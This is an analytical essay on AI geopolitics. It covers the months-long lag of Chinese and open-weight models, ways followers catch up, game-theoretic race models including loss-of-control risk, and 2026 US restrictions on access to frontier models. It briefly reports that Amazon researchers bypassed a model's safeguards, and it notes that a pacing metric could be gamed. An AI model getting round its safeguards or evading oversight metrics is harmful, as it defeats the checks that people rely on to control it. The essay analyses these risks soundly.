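Rivals can copy a tool quickly if it is mostly software, like the modules that improved weak models in *PieArena*. Copying takes longer if the tool needs secure hardware, or private data such as intercepted messages. Adoption may be the slowest step, even when a tool is available to everyone. Anyone in New Jersey could hire a lawyer, but the towns took years to do so as often as the unions did.

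### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers have good measurements only of how long rivals take to match the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI ability into one index, found that American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

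The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found slightly longer gaps. In April 2026 it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with ones only two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. It later judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, to be similar to an American model from the previous December.

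The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to have narrowed for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". In Moonshot's published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

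K3 did much worse on the hardest cyber tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 did not achieve it for any.

Some reports express the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which depends heavily on how hard the tests are and can make the gap look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7% in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but when the task was to rewrite software in another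 programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. CAISI estimates that, overall, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of completing a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of completing.

A lag of four to eight months seems about right for mid-2026, with a larger gap on the hardest tasks. A single company's lead over its rivals is much shorter. In Epoch's figures from the spring, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, half the average gap between open and closed models. One company could keep an exclusive advantage for long only if it kept a much better model private, or if its government merged the competitors or took control of them.

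### How followers catch up

A rival that is behind can do the research itself. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that around 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, so China has people who could make the same discoveries.

A rival can also read what the leader publishes, although the leading companies now publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code or how much data they use, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's AI Index. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, only 15 came with training code.

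In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This is cheap, but the new model can learn only from what appears in those answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks, plausibly because American companies block many requests for attack code and so leave a copier few examples to learn from. A leader could similarly refuse to sell its best negotiating tool, but the follower would still see every message the tool sent it during talks and could learn from those.

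Open weights are the easiest way for a follower to get these capabilities, because it only has to download a file. Most countries will never train a frontier model, so the four-month gap between open and closed models matters more to them than the gap between China and the United States. UK AISI points out that a developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. During a dispute, a leader could cut off a follower's access to a closed model, but not to an open one the follower has already downloaded.

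Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Secrets may spread less this way if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know the important ones. Foreign intelligence services would also have fewer people to recruit.

A follower whose spy steals the leader's model weights closes the first gap in a day. It then has the leader's current model but may not know how to build the next one. If the follower can't improve the stolen model and the leader's ability doubles every four months, the leader will again be four times as capable after eight months. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay republished by Kritik Bakış, treats the ease of catching up as one of the main unknowns about AI, and lists espionage and leaked weights among the ways others could quickly copy a breakthrough.

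### Technologies that spread slowly

Some military technologies have stayed exclusive for much longer than any AI model. The United States put its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, into service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. The basic physics was never secret. American engineers used published work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev to calculate how a shape reflects radar. But a rival also had to make the engines, the radar-absorbing coatings and the very precise surfaces, and maintain them all.

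Satellite navigation systems spread slowly for a different reason. Most countries never built one because they could use the American system, GPS, for free, although the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. The Soviet Union launched its first satellites for a rival system in 1982, four years after the first GPS satellite, and both countries had a full set by early 1996. Russia then ran short of money, let its system decay, and didn't restore full coverage until 2011. China's system began serving the whole world in 2020.

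A perfect copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make, but the chips that train and run the model are much harder to copy, more like a stealth aircraft. A leader could therefore lose its advantage in models within months and still have an advantage in hardware years later.

### What could make the lead longer

China has much less computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects the Chinese site to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

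Chip production is even more unequal. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times Huawei's supply of it in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, the amount of computing Nvidia gets from each unit of memory will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that Nvidia's total output of computing power would still be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028, compared with roughly 200 times in 2026.

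American export policy could change this faster than Chinese chip production could. CFR estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

These limits affect the training of new models most. A government needs far fewer chips to run a few AI negotiators than to train a new model, so a chip shortage wouldn't keep it from using a model it already had. A shortage would matter more for forecasts that rely on thousands of simulations.

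A leader can also use its best models privately before releasing them, and published comparisons leave out this period because they use release dates. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release, and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a measured gap of seven months is really ten. Followers also can't distil a model until they can query it.

The leader may also be speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's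 version of Epoch's index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Diplomacy has few such tasks, so negotiating tools may not be improving as quickly.

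Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The company evidently thinks a rival could catch up faster just by reading about its methods.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if overall AI progress has doubled in speed without extra computing power, research labour must have sped up four to nine times. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. The calculation assumes these matter equally, which makes the speed-up in labour the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

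Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.

In the same simple model, chips matter because a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power for experiments would need ten times as much research labour to find new algorithms at the same rate. Chinese companies have nevertheless stayed within several months of the frontier, probably in part because copying an idea takes fewer experiments than discovering it.

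### Why a constant lag can be a growing gap

A seven-month lag is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. A leader seven months ahead is about 3.4 times (2^(7/4)) as capable if ability doubles every four months, and about 11 times (2^(7/2)) as capable if it doubles every two.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
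| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times | 128 times |

The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, is one measure for which doubling has a clear meaning. METR originally found that this length doubled every seven months, but according to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*, it has since doubled about every three and a half months. A follower seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader's at the original rate, but only a quarter as long at the faster rate. The leader would not necessarily win four times as much in a negotiation.

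The published lags also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A follower deciding whether to wait or to act while it still can needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's current level.

The time since the leader was at the follower's level can be very different from the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, and the leader then doubles its speed for a year while the follower's speed stays the same. At the end of that year, the follower is where the leader was nine and a half months earlier, but at its own speed it needs 19 months to reach the leader's current level. Looking only at the first number would understate how far the follower has fallen behind.

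### Could a temporary lead become permanent?

RAND describes two views of an early lead in human-level AI. In one, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and the only uncertainty is how long it takes. In the other, AI differs enough from those technologies that the leader can entrench its position permanently.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores one way that a leader might entrench itself without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But advanced AI might make growth itself speed up. Suppose an economy doubles in four years, then in two years, one year, six months and finally three months. A follower goes through exactly the same stages a year later. At the end of each doubling, the leader's economy is larger than the follower's by this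 factor:

| Leader's latest doubling took | Leader's size relative to the follower |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 4.8 |

If the acceleration continued long enough, the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. In work it calls speculative, Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to. Selling its AI abroad or building factories there would make other economies grow faster too, so the country would probably have to give up a lot of profitable trade to pull so far ahead.

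The gap also closes if growth stops speeding up for long enough. In the example, if the leader's economy stopped growing after the last doubling, the follower's would be the same size a year later. A shortage of energy, land or raw materials could stop the leader's growth. The leader would then have dominated for only a few years, although it could do a lot in that time to prevent the follower from catching up.

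Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose the ability to compete. This would follow if AI came to dominate economies and statecraft and most of the gains went to American developers, as the essay assumes. But a country that can run a good open-weight model keeps some of those gains, even if it can't build one itself.

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on whether AI speeds up followers' research as much as it did the leader's. If a follower gets the same speedup seven months later, it stays seven months behind, but the gap in ability grows for as long as progress keeps accelerating. The lag shrinks if the follower can use open models or copied methods sooner, and grows if it lacks the chips to use them.

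The record up to mid-2026 favours the view that rivals catch up, because their lag in months has stayed about the same or shortened. It is weaker evidence about the future, since AI did little to speed up research for most of that period. Cotra writes that if faster research produces AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

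### Is a good enough model enough?

A follower may not need to match the leader. Chinese companies have bet on open models made with what the German broadcaster DW calls "good enough" technology, and this might work well in price negotiations. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the small open-weight model Gemma 4 31B did slightly better than GPT-5.5, while the much older GPT-4o-mini did far worse. A follower with a very weak model would lose a lot, but extra capability seems to add little above some level.

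The advantage of a better model is also limited. A negotiator can't take more than the whole surplus, and a forecaster can't predict an event that is truly random. If a follower's forecasts are already close to the best possible, a model 11 times as capable by some other measure can't improve on them much.

Having the better model matters more when one side's AI is trying to defeat the other's. A follower's auditor has to find whatever the leader's AI has hidden, and an auditor that is slightly too weak may find nothing, just as Kimi K3 failed to produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of 41 flaws. An AI that is slightly too weak may also fail to protect a delegation's messages. A follower could therefore negotiate almost as well as the leader but be unable to check the leader's promises or keep its own negotiating limits secret.

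Cheap models make up for some of this. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a follower could run the Chinese model about 70 times for the same money. A forecaster could use the extra runs to simulate many more ways that talks might go. They would help an auditor much less if every run missed the same hidden flaw.

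## How does the expected prize for being first affect the race?

The more a party gains by finishing first rather than second, the more reason it has to hurry. If the winner can dictate to everyone else, each party has a reason to hurry even when that is dangerous. Several recent formal models assign a value to the prize and calculate when it outweighs the danger. Most of them concern human-level AI or superintelligence, but coordination tools run on the same general-purpose AI models, so a race for one is largely a race for the other.

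### When the cost of disaster drops out

The bleakest result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. Two states can each deploy human-level AI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

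- First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster costs each state 400, and the second state gets no share of the benefit. Going first is then better than going second if a safe AI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 50, the first state expects to lose 50 and the second to lose 80, so each would rather go first even though it expects to lose by deploying. The first state expects to gain from deployment only if a safe AI is worth more than 112.5, and the two states together expect to gain only if it is worth more than 212.5. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the threshold for the first state to gain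 would rise from 112.5 to 1,012.5, but the threshold for preferring to go first would stay at 12.5.

A state has more reason to race if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 40. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would want to go first even if the AI were worth nothing.

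The first of the model's three remedies is to share the prize. Giving the second state a quarter of it raises the threshold only from 12.5 to 25. Reaching the socially best threshold of 212.5 requires a share of about 47%, which the winner would have to hand over when nobody could force it to.

Another remedy is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys, so that it doesn't cancel out. Even a liability of 100 would raise the threshold to 37.5, but raising it to 212.5 would require a liability of 800, twice the cost of the disaster to each state. Because nobody could collect a liability after an extinction, the paper proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

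Verification helps early in the race, because a state that can see its rival is years from deploying has no reason to rush. But near the end, a lagging state may learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system to avoid that. The paper recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that states fear losing less.

### When stopping is in a state's interest

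*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control is worth −C to both states.

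"Pausing" in the formulas is closer to slow and perfectly safe development, since one state still wins if both pause. Between two equal states, each then wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time at the lower level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider. Their formulas give these thresholds for equal states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
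|---|---|---|
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | At any C | C above 2.0 |

A government that equates losing control with extinction might well put C above 8.9, and it would then pause whatever its rival did. One that expects a damaging but survivable accident might put C below 1.6 and race. The thresholds also depend on how much speed helps. Doubling the technological uncertainty makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race, and the figures in the first row fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

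A head start can make the two sides behave differently. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides acted alike. The leader will pause once C is above about 1, even if the follower races. The follower will keep racing until C reaches 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Between those two values of C, the leader pauses while the follower races.

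Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing opinion polls, international summits and new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't show that governments fear losing control more than they want to win. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Will the other side stop?

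The preemption model compares only going first and going second, because it assumes that if a state doesn't deploy, its rival will. In the example with an AI worth 50, both states would get 0 if neither deployed, which is far better than losing 50 or 80. The preemption model leaves this outcome out, but the moratorium model includes it. The moratorium model also makes the danger depend on who wins, so a careful state can reduce the risk by beating a reckless one. A state can ignore the harm from a disaster when deciding whether to deploy only if its rival is sure to deploy and would be exactly as careful.

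Each model could therefore accurately describe a different stage of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is rushing.

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which a state should race if it expects its rival to race and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the rival did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma because it measures a state's security only by its capability relative to its rival's and leaves out disasters that would hit both.

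With payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough. But another of its examples requires much more trust. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. The first example requires little trust because a state loses much less if its rival betrays it than it gains if both hold back.

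The paper also argues that the prize and the danger grow together. Superintelligence would probably give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. This argument is much weaker for AI tools that negotiate or forecast better, which offer a smaller prize but pose no comparable risk of disaster.

### Racing and pacing

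In the moratorium model, each state chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) instead lets two firms speed up, slow down or stop at any time. A safety threshold, representing how much capability people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Racing means always going at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

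Suppose, for illustration, that a firm developing at top speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of top speed, and that the yearly risk is the same however far above it the firms are. Each firm's profits then grow at 20% a year if both race and 10% if both pace.

- **Risk below 10% a year:** The extra growth from racing is worth more than the safety from pacing. The firms race, and they would not want a pacing agreement.
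- **Risk between 10% and 20%:** Both firms would be better off pacing, but either outcome can last. Against a rival that always races, a firm that slows to the threshold's speed gives up 20 points of growth to avoid a smaller risk.
- **Risk above 20%:** Pacing can last and constant racing can't, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

A bigger reward for progress moves both boundaries up. If top speed raised a firm's own profits at 45% a year, the boundaries would be 12.5% and 22.5%. If each firm's progress instead hurt its rival more, at 30% a year, the lower boundary would fall to 5% and the upper would stay at 20%. The firms would then gain more from pacing together but would have no more reason to start pacing alone.

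In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may have to give up its lead. A firm that is behind always goes at top speed. A leader level with the threshold slows to the threshold's speed until the follower catches up, and then both pace. A leader moderately above the threshold may stop completely until safety or the follower catches up. In the middle range of risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the follower will slow down once the firms are level. In one example by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader facing a follower that will never slow down gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting for it first, so it races. A leader very far above the threshold races in any case, because waiting would take too long.

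Secrecy makes pacing harder. When the risk is in the middle range, what keeps each firm in line is the prospect that its rival will start racing once it notices any cheating. But a firm that can keep a new model internal for six months can race for six months before its rival reacts, and it keeps the resulting lead. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30% a year, these are the longest delays that pacing can survive:

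| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay before rivals see a new model |
|---|---|
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress and make it public.

### Does it help to know how close the race is?

The effect of the prize depends partly on how reliably a small lead wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can each sacrifice safety for speed. Both compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are nearly level. On balance, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, unless even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory.

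The atomic bomb shows how ignorance can drive a lopsided race. The United States didn't know how little progress Germany had made, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". A good AI forecaster might have calmed that race. But in a close race for a decisive prize, the same forecaster could produce the last-minute rush in the preemption model. The rivals' behavior also depends on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if rivals are only moderately adversarial, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

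The race also depends on how soon each side learns that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. If they learn fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has.

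This temptation can make better monitoring harmful. Suppose each firm also suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection means that a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and an early stop can become impossible. Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again, because a rival then responds to it almost at once. Two governments that improve their verification only partway could be worse off than if they had not improved it at all.

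### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons AI companies rush. They want to win the market, and each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. In Gan's main scenario, three companies compete for a prize worth half of the industry's total value, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. A shared speed limit set to maximise their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

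Halving the prize's share of industry value would cut the risk from 75% to 49%. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the risk would be 12%. The prize looks less important if the companies are first assumed to take full account of the danger they create. Averaging the results with and without that assumption, Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, or 44% in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25% risk.

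These figures are illustrative, since the 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. Still, the model gives a useful sense of how little one company can do alone. If only one company adopted the common limit, its rivals would cut their research from 50% to just 35% of their computing power, and the industry would get 27% of the safety benefit.

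### Attempts at pacing in 2026

AI companies' leaders say they would like to slow down together. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said such an agreement was very hard to enforce. In September, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

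On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. If the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by speeding up.

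OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

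The proposed limits resemble the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and publishing figures makes progress harder to hide. Kaplan's objection is serious because if a company can become much more capable without its score changing, it can keep racing while appearing to pace itself. The exchange had produced no binding agreement by early December.

### When the prize is a bargaining tool

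In each of these models, the prize is a certain amount of money or power, not something that could itself change the chance of an agreement. An AI auditor or negotiator could also change how soon rivals detect cheating, how much they trust each other and whether the winner can make a binding commitment to share.

In the moratorium model, suppose the two sides could guarantee that a safe loser would get 30% of what the winner gets. W would fall from 1 to 0.7, and equal states could both pause if the harm from losing control were 0.8 instead of 1.6. A good auditor might make that guarantee believable. But if only the winner had the auditor, the winner could use it to organise embargoes or build a network that others had to join, and W might stay at 1.

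Rivals also need the guarantee before they race, but if the tools that would make it believable are part of the prize, they arrive only after someone has won. A leader could instead share discoveries early in return for a follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but under fewer conditions when the rewards for being ahead are high.

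## Does releasing the tools to everyone, or sharing them, change the result?

A leader could share its tools in several ways. It could publish the model weights so that anyone can run the tools (open release). It could keep the model on its own computers and let everyone use it from the same day (a hosted service). It could admit groups one after another (staged access). Or it could build and run a single mediator or auditor jointly with the follower.

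| Policy | Who gains | What the leader can withdraw | What people could misuse | Can the follower trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Followers that could never build the tools, and anyone with spare computing power | Future versions only | Everything, with nobody watching | Its questions stay private, but the model could still have hidden flaws |
| Hosted service for all | Every user, and the owner, who can see what users ask | Everything, at any moment | Less, because the owner can block bad uses | Only if it trusts the owner |
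| Staged access | Whoever is first on the list | Everything, including a place on the list | Early users could exploit those still waiting | Hardly, until its turn comes |
| Joint mediator or verifier | The parties that run it | Its own cooperation | Partners could collude against outsiders | Yes, if its experts helped to build it |

No policy does best on every test. An owner that can stop a cartel from using its tools can also watch a follower or cut it off, so a policy that prevents the owner from cutting off followers also prevents it from stopping the cartel.

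### How the United States allotted access in 2026

In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly had to decide who could use the best AI models first. These were general-purpose models, and the stated reasons were mostly about cybersecurity, not bargaining. The decisions still show how a leader behaves when it controls something its allies want.

Anthropic began with staged access, giving a preview of its Claude Mythos model in April to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". Mythos had already found thousands of unknown software flaws, and the company feared the model could make large cyberattacks more likely, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Before the government stepped in, organisations in more than 15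 countries had access, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities quickly, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no details.

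The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

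The order came on a Friday, and the G7 leaders met in France the following Monday. Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post report in which an American official called exempting any country "completely illogical". Diplomats at the summit did discuss a scheme for "trusted partners". The Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to officials and executives quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

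On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. That day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had requested this limit and that OpenAI had told it who the partners were. Press reports said the government had also approved each partner. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, cyber defenders and global partners.

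The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. But later that month, sources told CNBC that officials were now choosing who could use the two companies' newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

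In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only months earlier. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and added, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

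The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, also citing the Telegraph, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

The ban on foreign users lasted 18 days and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 lasted 13, much less than the months rivals need to catch up. Foreign partners waited longer for the strongest models. Although none of these reports mentions Washington demanding anything from its allies in return for access, one ally had to ask at a summit for access it had had the week before.

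### Access that the leader can take away

A leader can gain more by threatening to withdraw a tool than by charging fees for it. Suppose a follower earns 50 a year without a hosted planning service and 60 with it, after paying the fee. At first the leader could extract at most another 10 by threatening to end the service, because the follower could go back to earning 50.

Five years later, the follower has closed its own planning office and would earn only 35 if it lost the service. The leader can now demand up to 25 more. If it demands the full 25, the follower accepts because it can no longer manage without the tools, and is left with 35, less than it had before they existed. This outcome is hegemonic, even though the follower bought the service willingly at first.

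A spare tool protects the follower even if the follower hardly ever uses it. If the follower could switch to an open model and earn 55, the leader could demand at most 5. Open release can therefore reduce the leader's leverage even when its hosted service is much better than the open model. To get this protection, the follower has to keep the model installed, train some staff to use it, and have enough chips to run it.

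A company's threat to cut off a customer is less believable because the company would lose the customer's fee. A government that can order the company to cut off the customer doesn't have this problem. In June, for example, the Commerce Department made the decision and Anthropic lost the business. Losing one customer also matters less to a leader that has many, so it can cut one off as a warning to the rest.

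Anthropic made the clearest concessions in 2026. When the government lifted its controls, the company promised officials earlier access to new models, advance copies of its threat reports, and a large amount of computing power for testing. Some of this continued work the company and the government were already doing, so the ban may not have caused all of these concessions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could also threaten the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

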